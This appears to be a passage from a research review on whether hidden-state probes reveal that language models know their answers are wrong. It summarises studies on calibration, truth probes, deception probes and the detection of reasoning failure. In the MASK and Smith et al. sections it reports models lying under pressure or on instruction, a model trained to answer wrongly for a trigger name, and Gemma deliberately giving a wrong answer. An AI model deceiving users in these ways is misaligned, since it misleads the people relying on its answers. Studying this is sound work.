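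A high probe score is still open to the objections in the previous section. For instance, the probe might detect that a conclusion sounds odd, regardless of the premises. To check, Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the model's states as it read the conclusion without the premises. This candidate-only probe reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the probe with premises, so a large part of the signal had nothing to do with logic. The candidate-only probe reached 0.933 on negated conclusions, but only 0.592 when the invalid conclusion used the same words in exchanged roles, as when "the manager hired the auditor" becomes "the auditor hired the manager" (an invented pair). The probe with premises still reached 0.915 on these exchanged-role conclusions, which is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with its premises, though there were only 46 of them.

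A second task removes the problem. An ant makes a series of moves from the centre of a grid, and the model has to answer whether the ant ends at a given position. Each wrong position is the correct end of some other path, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a candidate-only probe scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

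Villuri and colleagues read the short-path result as a small version of the logic result, but it fits the general diagnosis less well. In the logic task, the margin's AUROC was 0.387 above chance and the probe's was 0.464 above, so the margin had more than four fifths of the probe's lead. On the short paths, the margin was 0.087 above chance and the probe 0.204, so the margin had less than half. The comparison is rough because AUROC does not measure amounts of information. Still, most of what the probe found in the one task where wording could not help was missing from the output, which looks more like weak concealment than miscalibration. A somewhat larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fits the threshold account better. Its margin reached an AUROC of 0.799 on the ant task, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 percent.

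### Answers that rank backwards

A badly placed threshold can reduce accuracy to 50 percent on a balanced test, but it can't make a model rank false statements above true ones. If we swap the valid and invalid labels in the six-number example, the AUROC drops to 1/9, and no threshold gets more than three of the six right. Laubrock (2026) makes this point against Villuri and colleagues' account in *Represented but misread* and gives real examples.

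Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. (This one is true, because Bokaro is in India.) He tested six models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six models, and two of the models also answered perfectly. But the raw version of OLMo 2 7B ranked the statements poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.71 when converted from Laubrock's measure, and the raw version of Apertus 1.5 8B ranked them mostly backwards, at about 0.27. Both answered "False" almost every time. From their accuracy alone, we would have guessed they had the same fault as Qwen3-0.6B.

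Laubrock offers a likely reason. He trained another probe on simple statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both models it ranked them backwards, which suggests that the hidden states recorded whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. The models' answers may have depended on the same association, though he did not test this statement by statement. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, both models answered almost perfectly.

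Laubrock concludes that the truth of the negated statements was available to the models and that they failed to use it. The perfect probe scores support this less than they seem to, because he trained and tested those probes only on statements containing "not". Such a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the association and reversing it. The probe would have learned the reversal from its training labels, so the model needn't have combined the fact with the negation. The ignorance explanation can therefore account for these perfect scores too.

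Villuri and colleagues also found reversed rankings when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4B model's AUROC fell to 0.03. Reversing the scores would raise it to 0.97, so the model had evidently sorted the conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50 percent. The unreliable uncertainty explanation allows for this kind of faulty connection between signal and answer, but correcting it requires reversing the scores, not just moving the threshold.

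A connection can also be right for one kind of material and wrong for another. In a further experiment, Laubrock added about 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI, to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. The model's AUROC for telling the two apart was then about 0.94 on other newspaper texts. On short chat messages it was about 0.34, below chance, because the features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in those chats.

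### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence seems to predict its errors less well than its margin does. When Goel and colleagues asked models for a confidence rating in a fixed format, the ratings collapsed to two values with indistinguishable error rates. Recalibration can't fix such ratings, because they don't rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

The internal signal may be much finer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. For the raw version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score correlated at 0.80 with accuracy after they grouped questions by accuracy. They describe the model's overconfidence as a failure to read out a signal it already has. The failure was worse when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in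 the same reply. The internal directions for accuracy and confidence were then largely opposed at one layer, with a cosine of −0.63, compared with 0.26 when the model only gave a rating.

However, they read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Like the question-only probes in the previous section, their probe predicted a success rate, possibly from the question's difficulty, and couldn't identify which of the 50 answers were wrong. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the model has an estimate of its own accuracy that it fails to report.

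### Natural questions and free answers

Villuri and colleagues' tasks are synthetic and in English, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. They caution that the results might not carry over to natural questions with imperfect labels. Some evidence suggests that the near-tie between probe and output does carry over. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on answers to medical exam questions. Their probe beat two common measures of output uncertainty, the spread of the model's word probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers, by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC. But the probe only matched the probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Its raw scores were also severely miscalibrated, unlike those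 of Liu and colleagues' probes, so probes are not inherently well calibrated.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a similar tie for computer code. Qwen2.5-Coder's probabilities for its own programs ranked them slightly better than a probe did (0.703 against 0.677). For DiffuCoder, which doesn't write strictly from left to right, the probe was slightly better (0.842 against 0.838).

When a model writes a free answer, its errors may be detectable from the text alone. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. With labels based on keywords, the classifier scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the classifier scored 0.947 on the 4B model's answers and the probe 0.818, and combining the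 classifier with the probe didn't help. The classifier did well because these models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text.

The labels were part of the problem. When the judges labeled the answers instead of a keyword match, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 percent. Keyword labels depend on how an answer is worded, so a probe trained on them can do well by tracking the wording, and it still did well when Villuri and colleagues tested it on new material.

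Kirin found much the same thing when choosing the best of four sampled answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers among the four, a probe chose a right one 34 times, and a selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final line did so 35 times. Most of the groups included an answer that no program could parse, and avoiding that answer was often enough to get a right one. With only parseable answers, the probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions, where chance would give about 21, but the simple selector did about as well.

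None of this rules out that the hidden states represented whether an answer was correct, and Villuri and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But a probe's success on free answers is poor evidence of such a representation until someone has tested a classifier on the visible text alone. The answers in question were also visibly bad, so we can't assume that the text baseline would do as well on an error like "Since 12 divides n², 12 divides n". That sentence is complete, tidy and about the right length, so a classifier that uses length and format would have no basis for flagging it.

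### The errors that a new threshold leaves

Even with a well-placed threshold, the 4B model gave 82 wrong answers out of 1,200. Villuri and colleagues' probe got 63.4 percent of these right, or 52. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 percent, compared with the model's 93.2, so it must also have been wrong about some 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly. The net gain is about 22 answers, so the probe's 52 correct answers don't show that the model knew better in 52 cases.

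If the probe's mistakes were independent of the model's, we would expect it to get about 95 percent of the 82 right too. It got far fewer right, so the probe and the model tend to be wrong about the same conclusions, as they would if both relied largely on the same signal. This fits unreliable uncertainty better than knowing misreport. If the model were knowingly misreporting, its hidden state should be clearest where its answer is wrong.

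A misplaced threshold can't explain the 52 cases. The model may have worked out something that its output layer failed to use. Or the probe, which was trained on labelled examples, may have made better use of cues such as an odd-sounding conclusion, much as fine-tuning improved GPT2-XL's own answers. Villuri and colleagues did not test whether changing the hidden states would change the answers, so their results can't show which explanation is right. To support larger claims about hidden knowledge, researchers need cases where the first explanation holds, preferably many, and some sign other than the probe's score that the model treats its own answer as false.

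## The case that the model knows its answer is wrong and says otherwise

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of lying is making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. No definition is universally accepted. According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers have recently argued that a liar need not intend to deceive. Without that condition, the traditional definition still requires the speaker to believe the statement is false.

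A statement can be a lie even if it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is lying, because he believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. Someone can also say something false without lying, if they sincerely believe it. Most of the probes described so far learned from labels that mark an answer as false, which doesn't show that the answer is a lie.

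Bluffing is harder to classify. A student who writes "clearly" before a step in a proof, with no idea whether the step holds, doesn't believe that it is false, so he hasn't lied on the traditional definition. But the encyclopedia also quotes an older wording, on which a lie is a statement by someone "who does not believe it", and the bluff would then count as a lie. The difference matters because a model with an unreliable uncertainty signal would bluff a great deal, claiming 95 percent confidence when its internal state doesn't settle the answer.

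### What a knowing misreport requires

A language model knowingly misreports only if it believes its answer is wrong and asserts it anyway. Quoting someone or writing a character's lines doesn't count as asserting. The answer must also differ from the belief for some reason, such as an instruction or a reward, and not because of an error in expressing the belief. A person who means "left" and says "right" has made that kind of error, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorted conclusions correctly but attached the wrong letters to them seems to have made a similar one. On the traditional definition, a knowing misreport is a lie if the model also intends to deceive.

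Removing the reason for a misreport should bring back the true answer, whereas a fault in the connection between signal and answer should persist.

### A classifier that "knows when it's lying"

The best-known version of the claim is the title of Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to explain that people once believed this, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", the writer is more likely to move on to other planets.

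Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. For most topics, they took a true sentence from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made it false by substituting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran the sentences through two models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, and trained a small neural network to classify each sentence as true or false from the model's hidden states. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about the test topic.

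At the best layer, the classifier labelled 71 percent of the sentences correctly for OPT and 83 percent for LLaMA2. OPT's own judgements, with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, were right about 54 percent of the time. The classifier also measured more than how probable a sentence was. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability nearly 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier gave the first sentence a 3 percent chance of being true and the second a 62 percent chance.

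The models had only read these sentences, not asserted them. Azaria and Mitchell therefore also had OPT write 245 factual sentences, about half of them true. The classifier's accuracy on these fell to 56 to 64 percent, depending on the layer, and it rated too many as true. With a threshold fitted on 30 percent of the sentences, it reached 65 to 71 percent accuracy on the rest. GPT-4, which saw only the text, labelled 84 percent correctly. Other researchers later found that the classifier fails on negated sentences.

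The paper's own account of why models write falsehoods doesn't involve lying. Azaria and Mitchell give three reasons:

- A model writes one token at a time and can't take a token back. "Pluto is the" leads naturally to "smallest", because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but the sentence is then hard to finish truthfully.
- Several correct completions may share the probability, so that a single wrong one comes out ahead of each.
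- The random choice of words sometimes picks a false one.

None of these gives the model a reason to misreport. In the Pluto case, the model might represent the sentence as false only after completing it, when it is too late to change it. If the model is then asked about the sentence, it can correct it, and we could suspect a knowing misreport only if it stands by the sentence. The invented model that gives its own proof step a 95 percent probability of being correct has had that opportunity to correct itself.

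### Reading the answer where the model gives it

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, worked with answers that models wrote freely. Earlier probes usually read the last token of an answer. Orgad and colleagues instead read the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Changing these tokens would change whether the answer is correct. For one of their four models, Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROCs on trivia, on a dataset about gender stereotypes and on mathematics were:

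| What the detector reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores for the answer (best of four measures) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| The model's own verdict when asked (best of two measures) | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hidden state at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

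Only the improvement over the probe at the end of the question could come from recognizing an error. That improvement is 0.09 on trivia, 0.10 on the stereotype questions and 0.20 on mathematics. It is much better evidence than a forecast alone. The probe's lead over the output is less certain. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the output scores reached 0.89 and the probe 0.95.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. On some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. On others, it gave more than ten different answers. A probe reading the hidden state of a single answer identified the questions with many different answers well (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models), but was much worse at identifying those with a steady wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This counts somewhat against the claim that the model knows its answer is wrong and says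 otherwise, because a model that knew the truth and had some reason to hide it would presumably give a steady wrong answer.

They then used the error-detecting probe to choose among the 30 answers. Its choices were more accurate than the model's usual answer on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including the group where the model mostly gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently generate a wrong one.

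The grouping makes the gain look larger because a majority vote fails on that group by definition, so almost any method that sometimes departs from the majority will do better. The probe's choices still suggest that it has information about the right answer. But Orgad and colleagues propose that the model answers wrongly because models learn to predict likely words, and mechanisms favouring likely words may override those favouring true ones. That would be a fault in how the signal affects the answer, as in unreliable uncertainty, rather than a reason to misreport.

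If a model had one internal mark for "this is false", a probe trained on one task should also detect it on another. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on datasets they weren't trained on, but they rarely did better than the model's output scores on the same answers. The comparison favored the probes, because it counted a probe that ranked the answers backwards as a success. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several separate encodings of truth, each tied to a skill.

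A probe can fail to transfer even if the model has a general signal of error, because the probe may have learned something specific to its training data. So the failure doesn't refute the claim that the model knows its answer is wrong and says otherwise. But until someone tests the probe on proof steps, an AUROC of 0.92 on one set of mathematics questions is little evidence that it can detect an error in a proof.

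### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues give "hidden knowledge" a formal definition. They take one question q and collect many correct and incorrect answers to it. For a scoring method S, knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (number of pairs).

An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method may also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

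The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used a language model to judge whether they were correct, and added the dataset's correct answer if the tested model hadn't produced it. The internal method of scoring answers was a linear probe. The external methods used the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.

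The probe had the highest K in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best external method. A lead of that size would mean, for example, that the probe ranked 70 percent of the pairs correctly if the external method ranked 50 percent correctly. The lead was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

This design addresses two of the objections to earlier results. All the answers in a comparison belong to the same question, so the probe can't outperform by recognizing hard questions. And K, like AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold, so the probe's lead can't be due to the misplaced threshold that causes most of the gap in some small models.

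The probe may have learned partly to favour answers that are typical for the model, because the correct training examples were mostly the model's most likely answers and the incorrect ones came from more random sampling. But that preference alone would not explain how the probe scored correct answers that the model never produced. On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue.

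One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
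| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. Yet the model would very probably give the wrong answer "BMW" and would confirm it with 94 percent probability, while the probe gives it a 2.4 percent probability of being correct.

But the probe also gives "Volvo", a correct answer, only 8 percent, and it scores every answer below 50 percent, so a low score doesn't mean that an answer is false. The scores show that the hidden states contain enough information to rank the answers, which is weaker evidence than a belief that "BMW" is wrong would require. A student who wrote "BMW" in an exam might pick out "Volvo Buses" at once from a list, but we wouldn't conclude that she thought her own answer was false when she wrote it. Nothing in the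 example gives Gemma a reason to hide the right answer, and the association between B58 and BMW is enough to explain the error.

The practical gain was also modest. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy across the three models from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0 percent. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models, and they suggest the differences between models could come from training data, training methods or architecture.

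### Giving the model a reason

Evidence that a model is knowingly misreporting its belief is much stronger if researchers find out what it believes in one conversation and give it a reason to say otherwise in another. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues did this for 30 models in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), without using a probe to identify the models' beliefs.

Each of Ren and colleagues' 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. They asked the model about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the replies were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief. They also gave the model a pressure prompt, which sets up a situation where honesty conflicts with some other aim. A second language model extracted what each reply claimed. If the claim under pressure contradicted the neutral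 answers, they counted it as a lie.

Among the ten models with published lie rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 percent of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0 percent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate when asked neutrally (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Ignorance can't explain that pattern, because the models that knew more tended to contradict themselves more often.

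The labels are imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic procedure agreed with them 86.4 percent of the time. They designed the situations to include an intent to mislead but did not check that the model had one, and they did not ask about its beliefs in every example. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the benchmark's six types of prompt has no neutral question because the prompt itself supplies the facts.

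Researchers can also tell a model to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how a dataset called Liars' Bench labels such cases. A user asks whether one of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a sentence that it otherwise judges correctly. These labels track what the model believes is false much more closely than an answer key does.

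Probes trained on instructed deception detect it very well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported near-perfect detection, according to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026). In that paper's own experiments on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes trained on varied writing styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model on styles they hadn't seen. So hidden states can differ reliably between deceptive and honest replies, and not just because of style. The paper acknowledges that it is still unknown whether the probes would also detect deception that nobody asked for. It also considers the possibility that they detect something that merely accompanies deception.

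### Why this doesn't carry over to ordinary mistakes

In these experiments, the model answers falsely because the prompt instructs it to deceive. The model has to represent that instruction to follow it, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. When a model makes a mistake about n² without being told to, a probe that relied on the instruction would miss the error, even if the model knew that its step was false.

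The examples also differ in what the model knows. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie only if the model otherwise gets it right. A model makes ordinary mistakes even without pressure. Suppose we apply the MASK procedure to the false step "since 12 divides n², 12 divides n", asking neutrally several times whether it holds, and the model always answers yes. MASK would record this as the model's belief and classify the step as an honest inaccuracy.

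Someone who thinks the model knows better must therefore say that the probe's score of 0.9 expresses the model's belief and that the answers it gives consistently without pressure don't. That may be right, but MASK doesn't support it, because its results depend on treating answers to neutral prompts as beliefs. The positive controls show that models can knowingly misreport, at least on MASK's definition of belief, but they don't make it likely that a model is doing so when it gives the same answer with and without pressure.

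A probe for instructed deception could still provide some evidence if researchers ran it on ordinary mistakes. If the probe had already detected several unrelated kinds of lie, a low score on a confident error would be evidence that the model wasn't knowingly misreporting its answer. A high score would be harder to interpret, because uncertainty might also produce one.

### Why verified lies are hard to find

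A probe for unprompted lies needs examples of such lies, with good evidence that the model was lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. That is a stricter standard than knowing misreport, but most of the difficulties they describe apply to both.

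Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it wants to play may make its owner believe it needs the toilet, without having any idea what the owner believes. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model is probably just carrying out a trained response. The training might also have changed which answer the model treats as right when the name appears.

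A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a contradiction between two conversations isn't a misreport. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, although strong evidence or jailbreak-like prompts could do it. But after MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Smith and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that claim to offer new evidence.

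In another case, the model seems to know that its answer is false but makes little effort to deceive. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues suspect that it was looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the demand for one letter. If we take the explanation at face value, Gemma knew the letter was wrong but hardly lied, because it immediately told the user.

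Smith and colleagues also consider ways around these difficulties. Researchers could look for statements the model knows are false and ignore whether it intends to deceive, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could rely on models that write out a plan to deceive before answering. Such a plan is usually clear evidence, but a probe trained on these cases may learn to recognize the written plan, and researchers would label a model "honest" if it deceived without writing one. Or they could train a false belief into a model by giving it invented documents. They would have to check that the belief had taken hold, using much the same questions as for any other model. If they had also trained the model to hide the belief, its answers could no longer confirm it.

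None of this shows that existing detectors fail on real lies. Smith and colleagues allow that a probe trained on simple cases might work on harder ones, but they object that nobody can yet check whether it does.

People who think models knowingly misreport see some promise in studying models that act as well as talk, such as coding agents. The best evidence that a person is being deceitful is an action that contradicts what the person said. In a conversation, a model produces only text, and two contradictory statements don't reveal which one it believes. Suppose the model insists that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n. Asked elsewhere for the smallest positive n for which 12 divides n², it answers 6. This contradicts its first claim, because 12 doesn't divide 6. MASK's rule would treat the model as having no belief on the point. Someone who thinks the model is knowingly misreporting would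 say that it believes the answer of 6 and that its claim about divisibility is the misreport.

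## Whether probes on reasoning and proofs detect errors or predict failure

A probe applied partway through a proof may be predicting that the problem is hard, that this attempt will end in a wrong answer, that the model is now unlikely to recover, or that the latest step is invalid. Only detecting an invalid step counts as recognizing an error. Most researchers train probes on whether the final answer was right, and that label doesn't distinguish among these possibilities.

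### Two attempts at one theorem

Suppose a model tries twice to prove that whenever 12 divides n², 36 also divides n². In the first attempt, it works through examples. It writes that n² is 36 when n = 6, 144 (4 × 36) when n = 12, and 324 (9 × 36) when n = 18, and continues until it reaches its length limit. Every line is true, but the attempt fails because no number of examples proves the theorem for all n.

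The second attempt opens with the false step "since 12 divides n², 12 divides n." A few lines later the model finds the counterexample n = 6 and drops the claim. It then argues that the primes 2 and 3 both divide n², so both divide n. Therefore 6 divides n, and 36 divides n². This argument is sound and doesn't need the false step.

| What a probe might predict | First attempt, at n = 18 | Second attempt, at the false step |
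|---|---|---|
| The problem is hard | Same answer for both | Same answer for both |
| This attempt will fail | Yes | No |
| The model is unlikely to recover | No, if it often switches to primes when we rerun it from here | No |
| This step is invalid | No | Yes |

A probe that predicted final results perfectly would flag the true line about 18 and pass the false one about n.

### Forecasts from the first few words

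David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of two 8-billion-parameter models as they began to reason about 1,500 mathematics problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. Four tokens leave hardly any room for a mistake, so the probe must have been predicting the outcome rather than detecting an error.

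Much of that forecast could reflect how hard the problems are. David took half the problems from the two easiest levels of a standard collection and half from the two hardest. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 percent of the easy half and 32.1 percent of the hard half. About 73 percent of the right answers are therefore in the easy half, and 82 percent of the wrong ones are in the hard half. A predictor that used only which half a problem came from, and nothing about the attempt, would rank 0.73 × 0.82, or 60 percent, of the right–wrong pairs correctly. Another 36 percent would be ties, which count half, so its AUROC would be about 0.77.

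Within each half, David's probe still reached 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, so it was detecting more than which half a problem belonged to. But the problems within each half also differ in topic and difficulty, which the probe could be detecting instead of errors. David had each model try each problem only once, so two attempts at the same problem can't be compared. The baselines were the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token. David's suggestion that Qwen3-8B "often recognizes its failing path" goes well beyond this evidence.

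The labels may also reflect the length limit. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so some of the "wrong" answers may only have been unfinished. Kirin had the same problem with school word questions. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6 percent of a model's answers counted as right. With 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the answers that a program could parse were right. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token limit would partly learn to predict which solutions will be long.

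### Comparing attempts at the same question

Kirin's main experiments use Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. On the first set of questions, the probabilities that the model gave to its own words had an AUROC of only 0.515, compared with 0.758 for the probe.

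To test how much of this result came from the difficulty of the questions, Kirin generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline six facts about each, including the length of the prompt and the number of rules needed for the proof. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Across questions, the hidden states therefore added little to the baseline, and possibly nothing.

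Adding difficulty to a baseline is an imperfect control, because it works only as well as the measure of difficulty. If the number of rules misses something that makes a question hard for this model, the probe gets the credit for picking that up. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question avoids the problem, since we don't have to measure difficulty at all. Suppose the probe's score is the sum of a part that depends on the question q and a part that depends on the attempt:

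score = d(q) + a(attempt).

When we subtract the scores of two attempts at the same question, d(q) cancels, whatever it contains.

In an invented example, a model gets 9 of 10 attempts right on one question and 2 of 10 on another. A question-only probe gives all attempts at the same question equal scores, and it scores the first question higher than the second. Its AUROC is 0.85 across all 99 pairs of a right and a wrong attempt, but 0.5 within each question.

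Kirin's probe passed this test on the logic questions. Among 73 pairs of answers from questions it had not seen in training, it scored the right answer higher 74 percent of the time (95 percent interval 64 to 83). The baseline using question features and word probabilities did so 52 percent of the time, so the probe's signal is not only difficulty. The pairs come from just 43 questions, though, because the test can only use questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On school word problems the figure was 53 percent, and 57 percent on a closely related model. Both intervals include chance.

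Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation, but it doesn't show that the probe recognizes errors rather than predicting them. In 78 percent of the 237 such pairs in the new set, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76 percent of those pairs and in only 52 percent of the others. It seems to have detected signs that an attempt would finish early, which is consistent with the model concluding too soon. A classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well, at 75 percent on the 73 pairs, so someone reading the text could have made much the same prediction.

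### Where recovery becomes unlikely

We can estimate a model's chance of recovery directly by rerunning it from different points in its own reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues did this for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. From a given step t they had the model write K new continuations, called rollouts, with K usually 8 or 16. The rollout rate is the share that succeed:

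p(t) = (continuations from step t that end in a right answer) / K.

Because a rate of zero may be bad luck, they also used the rates at later steps. The best reachable value at step t is the highest rollout rate at that step or any later one in the trace. The PIT step is the first step where this value is 0.1 or less. Suppose the rates at steps 0 to 5 are 6/8, 4/8, 0/8, 2/8, 0/8 and 0/8. The rate reaches zero at step 2, but two continuations from step 3 succeed, so the PIT step is step 4.

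Wrong traces fall into three types. In a capability gap, the best reachable value is 0.1 or less before the model starts reasoning. A PIT becomes unrecoverable partway through, and a near miss stays recoverable to the end. Among the 22,877 wrong traces from the 4B model that Subhnil and colleagues used to train one of their probes, about 55 percent were capability gaps, 39 percent PITs and 5 percent near misses.

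The first probe, trained on final answers, predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used features of the text. But unexpectedly, it was worst at catching the attempts that the model could no longer rescue. On the 8B model, it rated 81 percent of PITs and 80 percent of capability gaps as probably right at the final step, compared with 47 percent of near misses.

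One possible reason is that by the end of a PIT the model has settled on a wrong answer, and a settled wrong answer may resemble a settled right one. Orgad and colleagues' probe also had the most trouble identifying questions to which a model steadily gave the same wrong answer. The layers do contain information that separates PITs from near misses, since another probe that read the same layers but was trained on rollout rates ranked PITs lower. Subhnil and colleagues think this training produced the order, because near misses by definition end with higher rollout rates. They don't know how much of the reversal comes from the labels, because the two probes also differ in design.

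The probes did worse at locating the PIT step. PIT steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75 percent for the 8B model, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace's length. On 2,289 new PITs from the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the PIT step 46.9 percent of the time. A probe trained to find that step did so 46.3 percent of the time and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one training scheme and no clear gain under another. The only design they tested on the 8B model did worse than the rule.

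The hidden states might still mark the PIT step in a form that these probes missed. The labels are noisy because a few rollouts give only a rough estimate of the chance of recovery. Of 815 traces covered by two rounds of rollouts, 84 were assigned a different type in each round. For about half the traces, the probes also read the final step at a token that belongs to an earlier step.

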